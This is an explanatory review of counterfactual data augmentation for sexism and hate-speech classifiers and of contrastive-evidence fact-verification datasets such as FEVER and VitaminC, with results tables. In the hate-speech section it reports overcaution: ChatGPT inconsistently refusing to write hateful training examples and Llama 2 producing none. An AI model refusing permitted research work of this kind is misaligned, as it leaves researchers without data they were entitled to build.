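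When the two labels are equally common, the score is close to 1 for a text that the classifier labels correctly with confidence, 0 for a text that doesn't help it choose between the labels, and negative for a text that makes it favor the other label. Flan-T5 changed "more" to "less" in "Men are more willing to take risks than women". The edited sentence scored −1.91, so the classifier gave the sentence's intended label, not sexist, a probability of only about 13%. Very low scores often indicate a wrong label.

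The researchers then estimated how the score depends on an edit's source and type. On sexism, edits by Polyjuice and Flan-T5 scored about 0.29 lower than otherwise similar human edits. Edits that added a gender word scored 0.25 lower, and edits that deleted one scored 0.14 higher. The researchers suggest that programs often swapped one gender word for another and left the sentence sexist, whereas deleting the word usually made the sentence about something else. ChatGPT also tended to delete gender words, despite the example in its prompt, so its edits probably carry the same risk of wrongful flags as the human ones.

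The study doesn't show that making too many changes was harmful. In theory it should be, because a long rewrite keeps fewer of the original words and so cancels fewer accidental links between words and labels. But larger edits were slightly harder to learn from for sexism and slightly easier for hate speech, and the researchers did not train a classifier on ChatGPT's smaller edits alone.

A third fault was that ChatGPT sometimes refused to write a hateful version of a text, though at other times it complied with the same prompt. The researchers removed answers containing the phrase "As a language model", but other refusals entered the training data as examples of hate speech. Four of the five hate speech edits with the lowest scores were such refusals, including one that recommended kindness and respect. The study does not give the total number of refusals, so it is unclear how much of ChatGPT's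 42% failure rate comes from them.

A fourth possible fault is a narrow range of changes, but the evidence is only suggestive. ChatGPT's hate speech edits scored 0.06 higher than human ones, so they were easier to learn, and the researchers think they were too easy to help on new data. The five highest-scoring edits all contain the word "filthy", which ChatGPT mostly added to the name of a nationality or religion. One calls the coronavirus a filthy disease, which attacks no group, but the classifier was confident that it was hateful. A classifier can learn this pattern without learning much about hate. Five examples are a small sample, though, and the study didn't measure how varied the edits were.

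### GPT-4 and Mistral as editors

Newer models changed the label more often, but a second comparison still found a large gap. In *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Mistral models edit the hate speech data from Vidgen's team. They showed each model a similar text with its human edit, then asked it to find the words that determine the label, choose replacements and insert them. Meta's Llama 2 produced no hate speech edits because of its safety training.

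The table's second column gives the share of edits that a hate speech classifier assigned to the intended label. The third gives the edit's size as a fraction of the original's length. The last two give the accuracy of a classifier trained on originals and edits together.

| Editor | Label changed | Size of edit | Accuracy, edited test | Accuracy, original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (originals only) | | | 83.3% | 70.3% |
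| People | 87.4% | 0.31 | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.1% | 0.16 | 81.0% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4 | 76.5% | 0.49 | 86.0% | 69.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4% | 0.69 | 84.3% | 69.9% |
| Mistral 56B | 70.3% | 0.56 | 82.9% | 68.6% |

GPT-4 changed the label much more often than GPT-3.5, but it also rewrote three times as much text. GPT-3.5 made smaller edits than people did, whereas ChatGPT, a model from the same family, made larger ones in the earlier study. The size of an edit therefore depends heavily on the prompt. None of the automatic edits clearly improved the classifier, since GPT-4's gain of 2.7 points is smaller than the variation between training runs.

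The human edits raised accuracy by 24 points on the original test. This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 experiment on the same dataset, where BERT scored almost perfectly without edits and worse with them. The low starting score of 70.3% suggests that this training set was unusual in some way, and the gap between people and models may be narrower elsewhere. The classifier that judged the labels also comes from the Vidgen project, so it probably favours the project's own edits. Even so, it rejected 12.6% of the human edits, almost all of which people had judged correct, so the other figures in that column are rough too. Nguyen and colleagues did not test on outside data for hate speech.

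Researchers also tried using models instead of people to check edits. When they showed GPT-4 sentence pairs for natural language inference with a wrong label, it agreed with the label about 40% of the time. It also preferred its own edits to human ones, possibly because its edits contained no harmful content.

*Inclusive Counterfactual Generation* (Qureshi, Younus and Caton, 2024) instead finds that classifiers trained on ChatGPT's edits of hate speech can outperform those trained on human edits. The instructions to ChatGPT stressed inclusive language, and the paper argues that human editors often leave offensive content behind. Inclusive rewriting would mainly help with turning hateful text into harmless text, where a model has less reason to refuse.

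### Steering a smaller model in 2025

Later researchers have tried to control the edits more closely. For example, Bae and colleagues first identify which parts of speech matter most to a classifier's accuracy, then list the words of those types in the prompt so that the language model changes only them.

Van Supranes, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hate Speech Classifiers through a Gradient-assisted Energy-based Counterfactual Text Generation Strategy*, used a sampling method called GENES instead of relying on a prompt alone. Flan-T5 proposes many rewrites of a harmless comment, and a formula scores each one:

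score = exp(−β₁ × E₁ − β₂ × E₂).

E₁ is low when a classifier labels the rewrite hateful, E₂ is low when the rewrite resembles the original, and β₁ and β₂ set their weights. The method rejects any rewrite whose similarity to the original falls below a minimum. It also adjusts Flan-T5's internal state during generation to make the text more hateful.

In a test on 300 comments, a classifier labeled only 11% of the text produced by prompting Flan-T5 as abusive, compared with 50% for GENES. But GENES often just added an insult. For example, it changed "You could just stay in your state" to a sentence telling the reader to stay there and be dumb, which is rude but not hate speech.

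The researchers then added 800 automatically generated hateful edits to 5,000 Reddit comments, trained RoBERTa on the combined data, and measured macro F1 on three test sets. One test set comes from CADD, which is also the source of the training comments, and the other two consist of tweets.

| Edits added | CADD | AbuseEval | LatentHate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.829 | 0.696 | 0.681 | 0.735 |
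| Flan-T5, prompted | 0.812 | 0.729 | 0.585 | 0.709 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.826 | 0.739 | 0.633 | 0.733 |
| Flan-T5 with GENES | 0.830 | 0.750 | 0.578 | 0.719 |
| GENES guided by LatentHate | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.654 | 0.745 |

Automatic edits improved performance on AbuseEval, where most of the abuse consists of general insults like those the models write. They hurt performance on LatentHate, which counts only attacks on social groups. GENES raised the share of hateful tweets caught there from 76% to 93%, but precision fell from 0.66 to 0.57. With 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless tweets in the test set, this means the number of harmless tweets wrongly flagged rose from about 390 to about 700. Only the last version beat training without edits on average, but it used a classifier trained on LatentHate, so LatentHate was no longer an independent test.

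This experiment had no human edits, and apparently nobody has repeated the comparison with human editors on hate speech using a model newer than GPT-4. Two other 2025 studies add only indirect evidence. *Labels or Input?* reports that people rated machine-made harmless versions of hateful memes highly, and that training on them improved F1, especially in larger models. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* concerns swaps of group names. Language models wrote more correct Dutch than simpler methods, but training on their swaps did not make the classifier fairer, while training on swaps from two simpler methods did.

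### Asking a large model for the label directly

A language model can also label posts itself, which would make edited training data unnecessary. Sen and colleagues gave ChatGPT a definition of sexism or hate speech and a few labelled examples, then asked it to label all the test texts. It often did better than the RoBERTa classifiers trained on edits, particularly on HateCheck and in detecting sexism, but its results varied widely between datasets. Perspective, the commercial tool, beat the best trained classifier only on the hate speech posts from Gab.

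ChatGPT did not always answer in the required form, and 52% of its answers on the Reddit collection and 34% on Gab were unusable. The researchers counted the posts with unusable answers as harmless, and report that leaving them out instead did not change the results much.

The exception for sexism was a dataset of 20,000 posts published in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT did much worse on it than the trained classifiers did. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT had already seen the older test sets during its training. That could explain the drop, but the new dataset could also contain harder posts or define sexism differently from the prompt, and one dataset is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

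ChatGPT's 2023 scores are weak evidence about current models, which are several generations newer, and the 2026 study of HateCheck did not compare current models with classifiers trained on edits. A small classifier may still be worth training even if it is less accurate, because it is much cheaper to run on every post. RoBERTa has about 125 million parameters, compared with the 175 billion that Sen and colleagues give for ChatGPT.

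## Why do fact checkers need pairs of contradicting evidence?

A fact verification classifier receives a claim and some evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is insufficient to tell. Unlike a sexism classifier, which judges a single text, it has to consider two texts together, because the same claim can need a different verdict when the evidence changes. A classifier that relies on the claim alone will give the same verdict whatever the evidence is. In 2019, researchers found that classifiers could get many verdicts right on the best-known fact-checking dataset this way.

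### How annotators wrote the claims in FEVER

That dataset is FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), for which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had 50 trained annotators write 185,445 claims that can be checked against Wikipedia. An annotator saw a sentence from the introduction of a popular article and wrote short claims based on it, each about a single fact. The annotator then altered the claims in one of six ways: paraphrasing, negating, substituting something similar, substituting something dissimilar, generalizing, or making the claim more specific. The original claims restate Wikipedia, so the false ones come mainly from these alterations.

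In a separate task, annotators gave each claim a verdict without knowing which sentence it came from, and recorded the sentences that justified the verdict. They had to rely on those sentences and ignore their own knowledge. For example, if the evidence only calls Shakira a Colombian singer, the right verdict on "Shakira is Canadian" is "not enough information", because a person can hold two citizenships. Five annotators labelled a sample of 7,506 claims and agreed moderately well (a Fleiss kappa of 0.68).

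The training data contain 80,035 supported claims, 29,775 refuted ones and 35,639 without enough information to judge. The development set, which researchers use to compare systems, has equal numbers of each, so a system that always gives the same verdict is right a third of the time.

During trials, Thorne and colleagues found that most annotators struggled to negate a claim in any way other than adding "not". To discourage this, they gave annotators more examples and changed the interface to highlight alterations that contained "not".

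### Verdicts from the claim alone

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on the claims in FEVER without the evidence. The table compares these classifiers with two systems that used evidence.

| Classifier | Uses evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same verdict | No | 33.3% |
| InferSent, random word representations | No | 54.1% |
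| InferSent, pretrained word representations | No | 57.3% |
| BERT | No | 61.7% |
| Decomposable attention | Yes | 52.1% |
| NSMN | Yes | 69.7% |

BERT came within 8 points of NSMN, the leading system in a competition based on FEVER, without any evidence. The comparison somewhat disadvantages systems that use evidence, because they may fail to find the right sentences. Decomposable attention, the baseline of Thorne's team, scored 52.1% when it had to search Wikipedia first and 80.8% when the researchers gave it the correct sentences. Evidence therefore helps a great deal, but a system can get a respectable score without using it.

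To find out which wordings gave the verdict away, Schuster and colleagues ranked pairs of words by a measure called local mutual information. For a phrase w and a verdict l, it is

p(w, l) × log(p(l | w) ÷ p(l)).

The first factor is high for a phrase that often occurs with the verdict. The second is high if the verdict is more common among claims with the phrase than among claims in general. Ranking phrases by p(l | w) alone would favour rare ones, since a phrase that occurs only once has p(l | w) = 1 for its verdict. The table shows p(l | w) for some of the highest-ranked phrases.

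| Phrase in the claim | Verdict it points to | Share in training data | Share in development data |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | Refuted | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | Refuted | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | Refuted | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | Refuted | 88% | 96% |
| least one | Supported | 90% | 77% |
| person who | Supported | 90% | 61% |
| award winning | Not enough information | 52% | 79% |

About 20% of the training claims are refuted, but a claim containing "did not" is about four times as likely to be refuted as the average claim. Frequent phrases could reveal the verdict for an estimated 34% of the refuted claims in the development set, 33% of the supported ones and 16% of those without enough information.

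The phrases probably come from the way annotators altered claims, because the quickest way to make a true claim false is to negate it. "Did not" still became the strongest sign of a refuted claim even though "not" was highlighted. The highlighting may even have led some annotators to use "failed to" and "refused to", which also negate a claim.

A classifier could also judge a claim correctly from general knowledge. BERT, for example, was trained on Wikipedia before FEVER. Schuster and colleagues tested this possibility with InferSent, an older neural network. Word representations learned from other text, which carry some knowledge of the world, improved its accuracy by only 3 points over random ones. They conclude that knowledge is not the main reason claim-only classifiers succeed, although a test on InferSent can't show how much BERT gained from training on Wikipedia.

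The shortcut's strength varies widely across other datasets. In *FEVEROUS* (2021), which also uses tables as evidence, a claim-only classifier was 58% accurate, against 56% for always choosing the most common verdict. The gap was similarly small in *AmbiFC* (2021), whose claims come from people's real information needs, at 62.2% against 60.5%. But in the multilingual dataset *X-FACT* (2021), a claim-only model did much better than always choosing the most common verdict, and on one test set it did slightly better than the model that used evidence.

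### Two claims and two sentences

Schuster and colleagues designed a test in which the claim alone does not reveal the label. For a claim and its evidence from FEVER, they wrote a second claim and a second evidence sentence that state a contrary fact. The new claim and evidence have the same relation as the original two, either support or refutation. Pairing each claim with the other's evidence reverses that relation, so each claim appears once with each label across the four pairs.

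*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) provides a real example. In January 2010 a Wikipedia editor changed the estimated population of Beaverton, Oregon, from 86,205 to 91,757. The old figure refutes the claim "More than 90K people live in Beaverton" and supports the claim "Less than 90,000 people live in Beaverton". The new figure supports the first claim and refutes the second.

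| Claim | Evidence: 86,205 people | Evidence: 91,757 people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90K people | Refutes | Supports |
| Less than 90,000 people | Supports | Refutes |

A classifier that reads only the claim must give the same verdict to both pairs that contain that claim. One pair is labelled "supports" and the other "refutes", so the classifier gets exactly one right, whatever it has learned about the wording, and its accuracy over the four pairs is 50%. A classifier that reads only the evidence also scores 50%, because each piece of evidence appears once with each verdict. Every phrase in a claim or in the evidence therefore appears equally often under both verdicts, so a phrase such as "more than" does not predict the verdict on its own.

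The design also defeats a classifier that reads both texts but adds up their words separately, as logistic regression on word counts does. Let a₁ and a₂ be the total scores of the two claims, let b₁ and b₂ be the total scores of the two evidence sentences, and let a positive sum mean "supports". To get every pair right, the classifier needs

a₁ + b₁ < 0 and a₂ + b₂ < 0 for the two "refutes" pairs,

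a₁ + b₂ > 0 and a₂ + b₁ > 0 for the two "supports" pairs.

Adding the first two conditions makes a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂ negative, and adding the last two makes the same total positive. No set of word weights can satisfy all four conditions, so such a classifier gets at most three of the four pairs right. A classifier has to compare the number in the claim with the number in the evidence to get all four right.

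### What happened on the symmetric test set

For their 2019 test, Schuster and colleagues expanded 239 claim-evidence pairs from FEVER to 956. For example, they took the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and a sentence from his biography, then wrote a new claim and biography that both call him American. They left out the verdict "not enough information" because such cases are easy to produce. Two people relabelled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended verdict 94% of the time.

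The table shows the accuracy of three classifiers trained on FEVER. The development scores cover only supported and refuted claims.

| Classifier | FEVER development set | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

All three lost more than 20 points. The drop also appears when BERT's results are averaged over five training runs. *Symmetric evaluation set based on the FEVER (fact verification) dataset*, the documentation for the released data, gives averages of 57.5% on the new pairs and 85.9% on the development set.

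However, the table somewhat overstates the problem. The researchers chose the 239 originals from pairs that NSMN had classified correctly, and the scores appear to cover only the three new pairs made from each. If so, NSMN was right on about 69% of the full set, compared with 50% for a classifier that reads only the claim. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, also found a smaller drop on part of a larger release of 1,420 symmetric pairs, where a BERT model trained only on FEVER scored 74.8%, compared with 86.9% on FEVER itself.

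The drop may not come entirely from reliance on phrases like "did not". About half of the sentences in the test are fictional, so a model that had learned from Wikipedia that Tim Roth is English might rely on that fact even when the evidence calls him American. This would also lower the model's score, and the test can't separate the two causes.

Schuster and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut without writing any new text. They weighted the training claims so that no phrase was strongly associated with one verdict. Among claims containing "did not", the refuted share fell from 83% to 35% after weighting. Training with these weights raised BERT's accuracy on the new pairs by only 3.3 points and lowered it by 1.6 points on the development set. Weighting can balance the phrases, but each claim still comes with evidence for only one verdict, so the training data contains no example of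 the same claim with a different verdict.

### Why removing the evidence is a weaker test

Large language models are trained on far more text than BERT, so they are more likely to have learned the answer before they see the evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by asking a model for a verdict and the sentences that justify it, deleting those sentences and asking again. A model that relies on evidence should switch to "not enough information". In one example from FEVER, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters judged that the evidence supported the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. When the researchers deleted the sentence it had cited, it kept its verdict and cited a sentence that does not support the claim. They found that models without special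 training often behave like this, and attribute it mostly to memorized knowledge.

Deleting evidence can leave the right answer uncertain, though, because other sentences may still support the claim. Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators search for every usable evidence sentence for 1% of FEVER's claims, and the regular annotators had found only 72% of them. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, one expert added 34 sentences, mostly film credits. A model that keeps its verdict after one sentence is deleted may be using another valid one. Because the annotations are incomplete, Deng and colleagues use three language models to look for missed evidence when they prepare their training data.

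Contradicting evidence shows more clearly whether a fact checker uses the evidence or relies on what it learned in training. If the only evidence says Queen formed in Paris, "supports" is the wrong verdict on the claim that Queen formed in London, whatever the model learned in training.

### How VitaminC turns Wikipedia edits into pairs

In 2019 Schuster's team decided that writing a symmetric dataset large enough for training would cost too much. Two years later, Schuster and two others solved much of that problem by using Wikipedia's edit history. When editors correct or update a sentence, the history keeps both the old and new versions. The resulting dataset, VitaminC, contains nearly 489,000 pairs of claims and evidence sentences.

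| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia revisions collected | about 200 million |
| Revised sentences examined by annotators | 304,671 |
| Revisions found to change a fact | 107,056 |
| Claim-evidence pairs from these revisions | 325,724 |
| Pairs from revisions that annotators wrote | 163,180 |

The researchers collected up to 500 recent revisions of each of the 5,000 most-viewed English articles, the articles these linked to, and every article used in FEVER. In May 2020 they added the articles on COVID-19. Most edits fix grammar, wording or formatting, so they trained BERT on a small labelled sample to pick out sentences in which a fact had probably changed. Annotators then checked the sentences it ranked highest. For example, they rejected an edit that replaced "stringent" actions against the virus with "drastic" ones, and accepted one that changed a claim that spayed animals gain weight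 to say that this is a superstition.

Seventy native English speakers wrote the claims. For each factual revision, they wrote one claim that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and another that the new sentence supports and the old one refutes. For the spaying example, the claims were "Spayed animals gain weight" and "Weight gain in spayed animals is a superstitious myth". The annotators also had to avoid copying phrases or exact numbers from the evidence where possible. Otherwise a claim would naturally share more words with the sentence that supports it, and a classifier could rely on that overlap. This is why the Beaverton claims refer to 90,000 people instead of using either population figure from the evidence.

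Facts that change often are not representative of all facts. In a sample of 100 claims from real revisions, 48% were about quantities, such as the number of COVID-19 cases or the earnings of a film. To cover more stable facts, annotators edited evidence sentences from FEVER to reverse whether they supported or refuted a claim, and wrote an opposite for each claim. In a sample of these synthetic claims, only 9% were about quantities, and 58% were about people, places or other named things.

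### Where the symmetry is incomplete

The synthetic part of VitaminC is fully symmetric, but the part from real revisions is not. Its verdicts are unbalanced.

| Source of the revision | Supports | Refutes | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia editors | 163,272 | 93,161 | 69,291 |
| Annotators | 81,590 | 81,590 | 0 |

The imbalance arises because many edits add a fact or delete one without replacing it. If an editor adds an actor's birthplace, the new sentence supports a claim about the birthplace, while the old one neither supports nor refutes it. Annotators wrote a single claim for such a revision. Judging by the counts, this happened for roughly half of the revisions, assuming every factual revision received one or two claims and each claim was paired with both versions of the sentence.

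The claim alone still doesn't help predict the label, because every claim has one sentence that supports it and one that refutes it or lacks the information. A claim-only classifier can do no better than guess "supports" every time, which is right for half the pairs. Schuster and colleagues trained one on the real part, and it reached exactly 50%. Leaving out the pairs labelled "not enough information" would bring back part of the shortcut, since many claims would appear only with evidence that supports them, and always guessing "supports" would be right 64% of the time.

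The pairs do less to stop a classifier from guessing the label from the evidence alone than from the claim alone. When a revision has two claims, each version of the sentence supports one and refutes the other. When it has only one claim, the longer version, with the added fact, supports it and the shorter version does not. A classifier could learn to treat detailed sentences as a sign of support. The researchers do not report how well a classifier does with only the evidence.

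These one-claim revisions also produce realistic examples of insufficient evidence. FEVER has no evidence for its claims labelled "not enough information", so researchers have to supply some, often a random sentence from a related article. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, show that classifiers can learn shortcuts from such substitutes. They trained DeBERTa, a BERT-like model, on scientific claims with different kinds of insufficient evidence. They tested it on 54 cases that people had confirmed to be difficult, where the evidence concerned the claim's subject but did not settle it. The model recognized none of these cases after training with an empty placeholder as the insufficient evidence, 22% after training with unrelated passages, and about 68% after training with closely related ones. An old Wikipedia sentence that lacks one fact resembles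 the closely related kind, though Qiu and colleagues did not test VitaminC.

### How this differs from editing tweets

VitaminC keeps the claim fixed and changes the evidence, whereas an editor who rewrites a sexist tweet changes the text that the classifier has to label. The closest parallel among the earlier datasets is the set of natural language inference pairs in which workers kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise.

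The design also keeps edited words from becoming new shortcuts, but only for revisions that have two claims. Edits to sexist tweets made gender words stronger signs of sexism. With two opposite claims about Beaverton, however, both 86,205 and 91,757 appear once under each verdict, so a Naive Bayes classifier would give neither number any weight.

Most of the edits in VitaminC also come from Wikipedia editors, who made about 107,000 of the revisions, while annotators made about 41,000, counting four pairs for each revision. The editors wanted to correct or update an article, so they had no reason to use the standard tricks of someone asked to reverse a label. The people who wrote the claims may have had such habits, but every claim appears with two verdicts, so a classifier can't infer the verdict from the claim's wording alone.

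Real edits are less consistent than commissioned ones. The Beaverton sentence also stated that the population was "almost 14% more than the 2000 census figure" of 76,129. The editor changed the population to 91,757, which is 20.5% more than the census figure, but left the percentage unchanged. A careful reader could use the percentage to work out a population of about 87,000 and reject the claim that more than 90,000 people live there, but the dataset labels that pair "supports".

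## Does training on contrasting evidence make fact checkers more robust?

Classifiers trained on both VitaminC and FEVER reverse their verdicts more often when the evidence reverses, and they score 7 to 13 points higher on claims that people wrote to defeat FEVER-trained systems. Their accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims barely changes. The gain also appears when the number of training pairs stays the same, so more data cannot fully explain it. Cheaper methods, such as generating the pairs automatically or correcting for the claim's wording after training, have mostly given smaller or less certain gains.

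### The VitaminC experiments

Schuster and colleagues trained classifiers to read a claim and one evidence sentence and choose among the three verdicts. They supplied the right sentence each time, so their results don't cover the search for evidence. Most of the classifiers were versions of ALBERT, a relative of BERT that has fewer parameters because its layers share them.

The training data were FEVER, VitaminC, MNLI (a large dataset for natural language inference) and combinations of these. Besides the ordinary test sets, the researchers used five harder ones:

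- The adversarial set contains claims that teams in a 2019 contest wrote to defeat FEVER-trained systems.
- The symmetric set contains the paired claims and evidence from the team's 2019 study.
- The triggers set contains 186 FEVER claims, reworded to include words that tend to mislead classifiers.
- ANLI contains inference problems that crowdworkers wrote over three rounds to fool classifiers.
- The contrast set gives FEVER claims new evidence that calls for a different verdict. The score is the share of claims for which the classifier changes its verdict.

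The table shows results for the larger ALBERT model, in percent.

| Training data | FEVER | VitaminC, real | VitaminC, synthetic | Adversarial | Symmetric | Triggers | ANLI | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.5 | 58.6 | 84.2 | 72.6 | 87.1 | 32.8 | 36.0 | 64.6 |
| FEVER and MNLI | 96.8 | 61.2 | 86.8 | 70.0 | 89.8 | 43.6 | 37.7 | 70.4 |
| VitaminC | 76.0 | 88.6 | 93.8 | 82.5 | 94.8 | 67.2 | 42.7 | 89.6 |
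| VitaminC and FEVER | 96.1 | 88.9 | 94.0 | 80.9 | 94.8 | 65.6 | 40.3 | 90.9 |

ALBERT changed its verdict in 65% of the contrasting cases without VitaminC in its training data and in 91% with it. The smaller ALBERT model went from 56% to 86%, the figures the researchers highlight.

The paper also reports gains of 10% on adversarial fact verification and 6% on adversarial inference (ANLI). Those gains match those of the larger model trained on VitaminC alone, which scored only 76% on ordinary FEVER claims, about 20 points less than the model trained on FEVER. Training on a mixture of the two datasets is the better choice for a system that must handle both kinds of claim. It gained 8.4 points on the adversarial fact-verification set and 4.3 on ANLI, and lost less than half a point on FEVER. Even the best ANLI score, 42.7%, is not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels.

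Part of the 20-point drop on FEVER probably comes from losing the claim-only shortcut, which still works on FEVER's own test claims. The "not enough information" cases are also constructed differently in the two datasets, so a classifier trained on old Wikipedia sentences may misjudge the evidence that FEVER uses for this verdict. The scores are not broken down by verdict, so the size of each effect is unknown.

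Adding FEVER to the VitaminC training data lowered accuracy on the adversarial set for all three models, by 1.6 points for the larger ALBERT, 2.6 for the smaller one and 11.5 for BERT. This fits the shortcut explanation, since adding FEVER reintroduces its misleading phrases.

The best evidence that training on VitaminC teaches something general is a test on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset. The larger ALBERT scored 79% after training only on VitaminC, but 38% after training only on FEVER, with no inference data in either case. Training on VitaminC apparently taught it more about how one sentence relates to another.

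### Contrast or simply more data

VitaminC has 370,653 training pairs and FEVER has 145,449, so a classifier trained on both has about three and a half times as much training text as one trained on FEVER alone. Schuster and colleagues trained every classifier for the same number of steps, repeating the smaller datasets as needed, but the classifier with more data was still trained on a greater variety of claims.

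MNLI is a partial control because it also adds many sentence pairs but has no contrasting evidence. The table compares accuracy on the adversarial set.

| Model | FEVER only | FEVER and MNLI | FEVER and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, smaller | 62.0% | 64.0% | 68.8% |
| ALBERT, larger | 72.6% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| BERT | 52.1% | 63.1% | 64.8% |

The researchers conclude that MNLI has a limited effect on adversarial examples. That holds for ALBERT but not for BERT, which gained 11 points from MNLI, almost as much as the roughly 13 it gained from VitaminC. The BERT model trained on FEVER alone may have turned out badly, since it scored 87.2% on ordinary FEVER claims, compared with 95.6% when MNLI was added.

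Another control trained the larger ALBERT on FEVER plus ANLI, whose examples, like the adversarial claims, were written to fool classifiers. Accuracy was 73% on the adversarial set, about the same as with FEVER alone, and 34% on the triggers set. Hard examples are therefore not enough by themselves to make a fact checker robust, at least when they come from another task.

One experiment held the training set at 100,000 supported and refuted pairs, varied the proportion that came from VitaminC, and trained three times on each mixture. Accuracy on the adversarial and symmetric sets kept rising as the share of VitaminC grew. The all-FEVER mixture used nearly all of the roughly 110,000 such pairs that FEVER can provide. This is good evidence that a VitaminC pair improves robustness more than a FEVER pair.

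This is weaker evidence that the contrast caused the gain. VitaminC claims also differ from FEVER claims in other ways, since their writers avoided copying phrases from the evidence and often wrote about quantities. It is also unclear how many of the 100,000 pairs had their contrasting partner in the sample. VitaminC has about 318,000 supported and refuted training pairs, so if the researchers drew from them at random, fewer than a third of the chosen pairs would have their partner in the training set. The gain would then come mostly from VitaminC's claims being less predictable from their wording, and only partly from the classifier seeing the same claim with two verdicts.

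Schuster and colleagues did not compare training on VitaminC claims with only one evidence sentence each to training on the same claims with both. That comparison would distinguish between these explanations.

Some of the tests also resemble the training data. Annotators made VitaminC's synthetic part by editing FEVER evidence, the same method the team had used for the symmetric set, and the contrast set also pairs FEVER claims with changed evidence. The 95% on the symmetric set may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the format. The adversarial set is more independent, because other teams wrote it for other purposes. The triggers set is also independent, but it is so small that scores vary widely. Training on VitaminC alone gave 86.7% on it with the smaller ALBERT and 67.2% with the larger one.

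### Pairs written by a program

VitaminC took a great deal of manual work, so researchers have looked for automatic ways to make contrasting pairs. *CrossAug* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2021) starts from a claim that the evidence supports. BART, a language model that rewrites text, turns the claim into a false one, and a program then replaces the matching phrase in the evidence so that it supports the false claim. For example, the length of a film shoot might change from 30 days to less than 10 days in both the claim and the evidence. Pairing each claim with each evidence sentence gives the same four-pair arrangement as the symmetric set.

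*IBADR* (2023), a later study of ways to remove shortcuts from training data, reports that CrossAug scores 85.3% on FEVER and 68.9% on the first version of the symmetric set. BERT trained on FEVER alone averages 85.9% and 57.5% on those tests, according to the symmetric set's documentation. This suggests that CrossAug gains about 11 points on the symmetric set and loses less than one on FEVER, although the figures come from different studies.

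CrossAug edits one sentence at a time, which fails when a claim depends on several sentences. *EXPLAIN, EDIT, GENERATE* (Zhu, Si and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a claim that the best newcomer of the 1997 CART racing season drives a Ford Fusion in another series. The newcomer is identified as Patrick Carpentier in one evidence sentence, and Carpentier is described as driving the Ford in another. If a program changes his name in only one of them, the two sentences no longer refer to the same driver, so they can't settle the claim.

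Their method, RACE, avoids this in five steps:

1. A program picks out the sentences and words in the evidence that determine the verdict.
2. For a supported claim, another program replaces dates, places and numbers with others from the dataset, or swaps the people or organizations. It makes the same change in every sentence.
3. A RoBERTa classifier judges the original claim against the new evidence, and RACE keeps the evidence only if the verdict is "refutes".
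4. A language model called T5 writes ten candidate claims that the new evidence should support. For claims that were refuted to begin with, it works from the unedited evidence.
5. The classifier discards candidates that do not reverse the verdict on the original evidence, and RACE keeps the remaining one closest to the original claim in meaning and names.

Zhu and colleagues applied RACE to HoVer, a dataset whose claims need two to four evidence sentences, and trained RoBERTa on the result. The table shows accuracy in percent. The fourth column is the average accuracy on four datasets about political news, science and health.

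| Data added to HoVer | Training pairs | FEVER | Outside subjects | VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18,171 | 76.7 | 54.9 | 67.1 |
| Random word changes | 36,342 | 73.6 | 54.3 | 59.6 |
| CrossAug | 29,174 | 65.9 | 50.2 | 61.7 |
| ChatGPT's edits | 24,171 | 77.8 | 50.5 | 68.1 |
| RACE with larger T5 | 26,638 | 78.1 | 55.6 | 67.7 |
| RACE with smaller T5 | 26,917 | 75.1 | 56.8 | 66.5 |

Doubling the training set with random word changes lowered accuracy on VitaminC by 7 points, so adding more text does not automatically help. CrossAug made every result in the table worse, probably because it was designed for claims that rest on a single sentence of evidence.

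The researchers say that RACE significantly improves accuracy on three of the outside datasets, but the gains are small and two of the test sets are very small. Scores move in steps of 0.84 points on the political news set and 0.53 on the science set, which implies about 119 and 188 claims. The smaller T5's gains of 4.2 and 2.7 points on these sets amount to five more correct verdicts on each. On VitaminC, RACE changed accuracy by less than a point in either direction, so accuracy stayed far below the 84% or more that classifiers reach after training on VitaminC itself.

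Editing the evidence seems to help. When the researchers skipped that stage and generated new claims directly from the original evidence, the smaller T5's score on VitaminC fell from 66.5% to 62.7%. But adding the edited evidence to the training data, paired with the original claim, did not reliably help. It raised the VitaminC score by 1.2 points with the smaller T5 and lowered it by 1.4 with the larger one.

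Automatic editing has the same problem here as with hate speech, in that many edits leave the label unchanged. A classifier trained on HoVer assigned the intended verdict to only 31% of CrossAug's new claims and 42% of ChatGPT's, compared with about 94% of RACE's. ChatGPT tended to add "not" or swap in an opposite word. RACE's figure is inflated because it had already used a very similar classifier to remove claims that failed. Before that filtering, 84% passed. Some of the remaining claims are also strange. From evidence about *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, RACE produced a claim that Marmalade Atkins, a fictional character, directed a romantic comedy in 1948.

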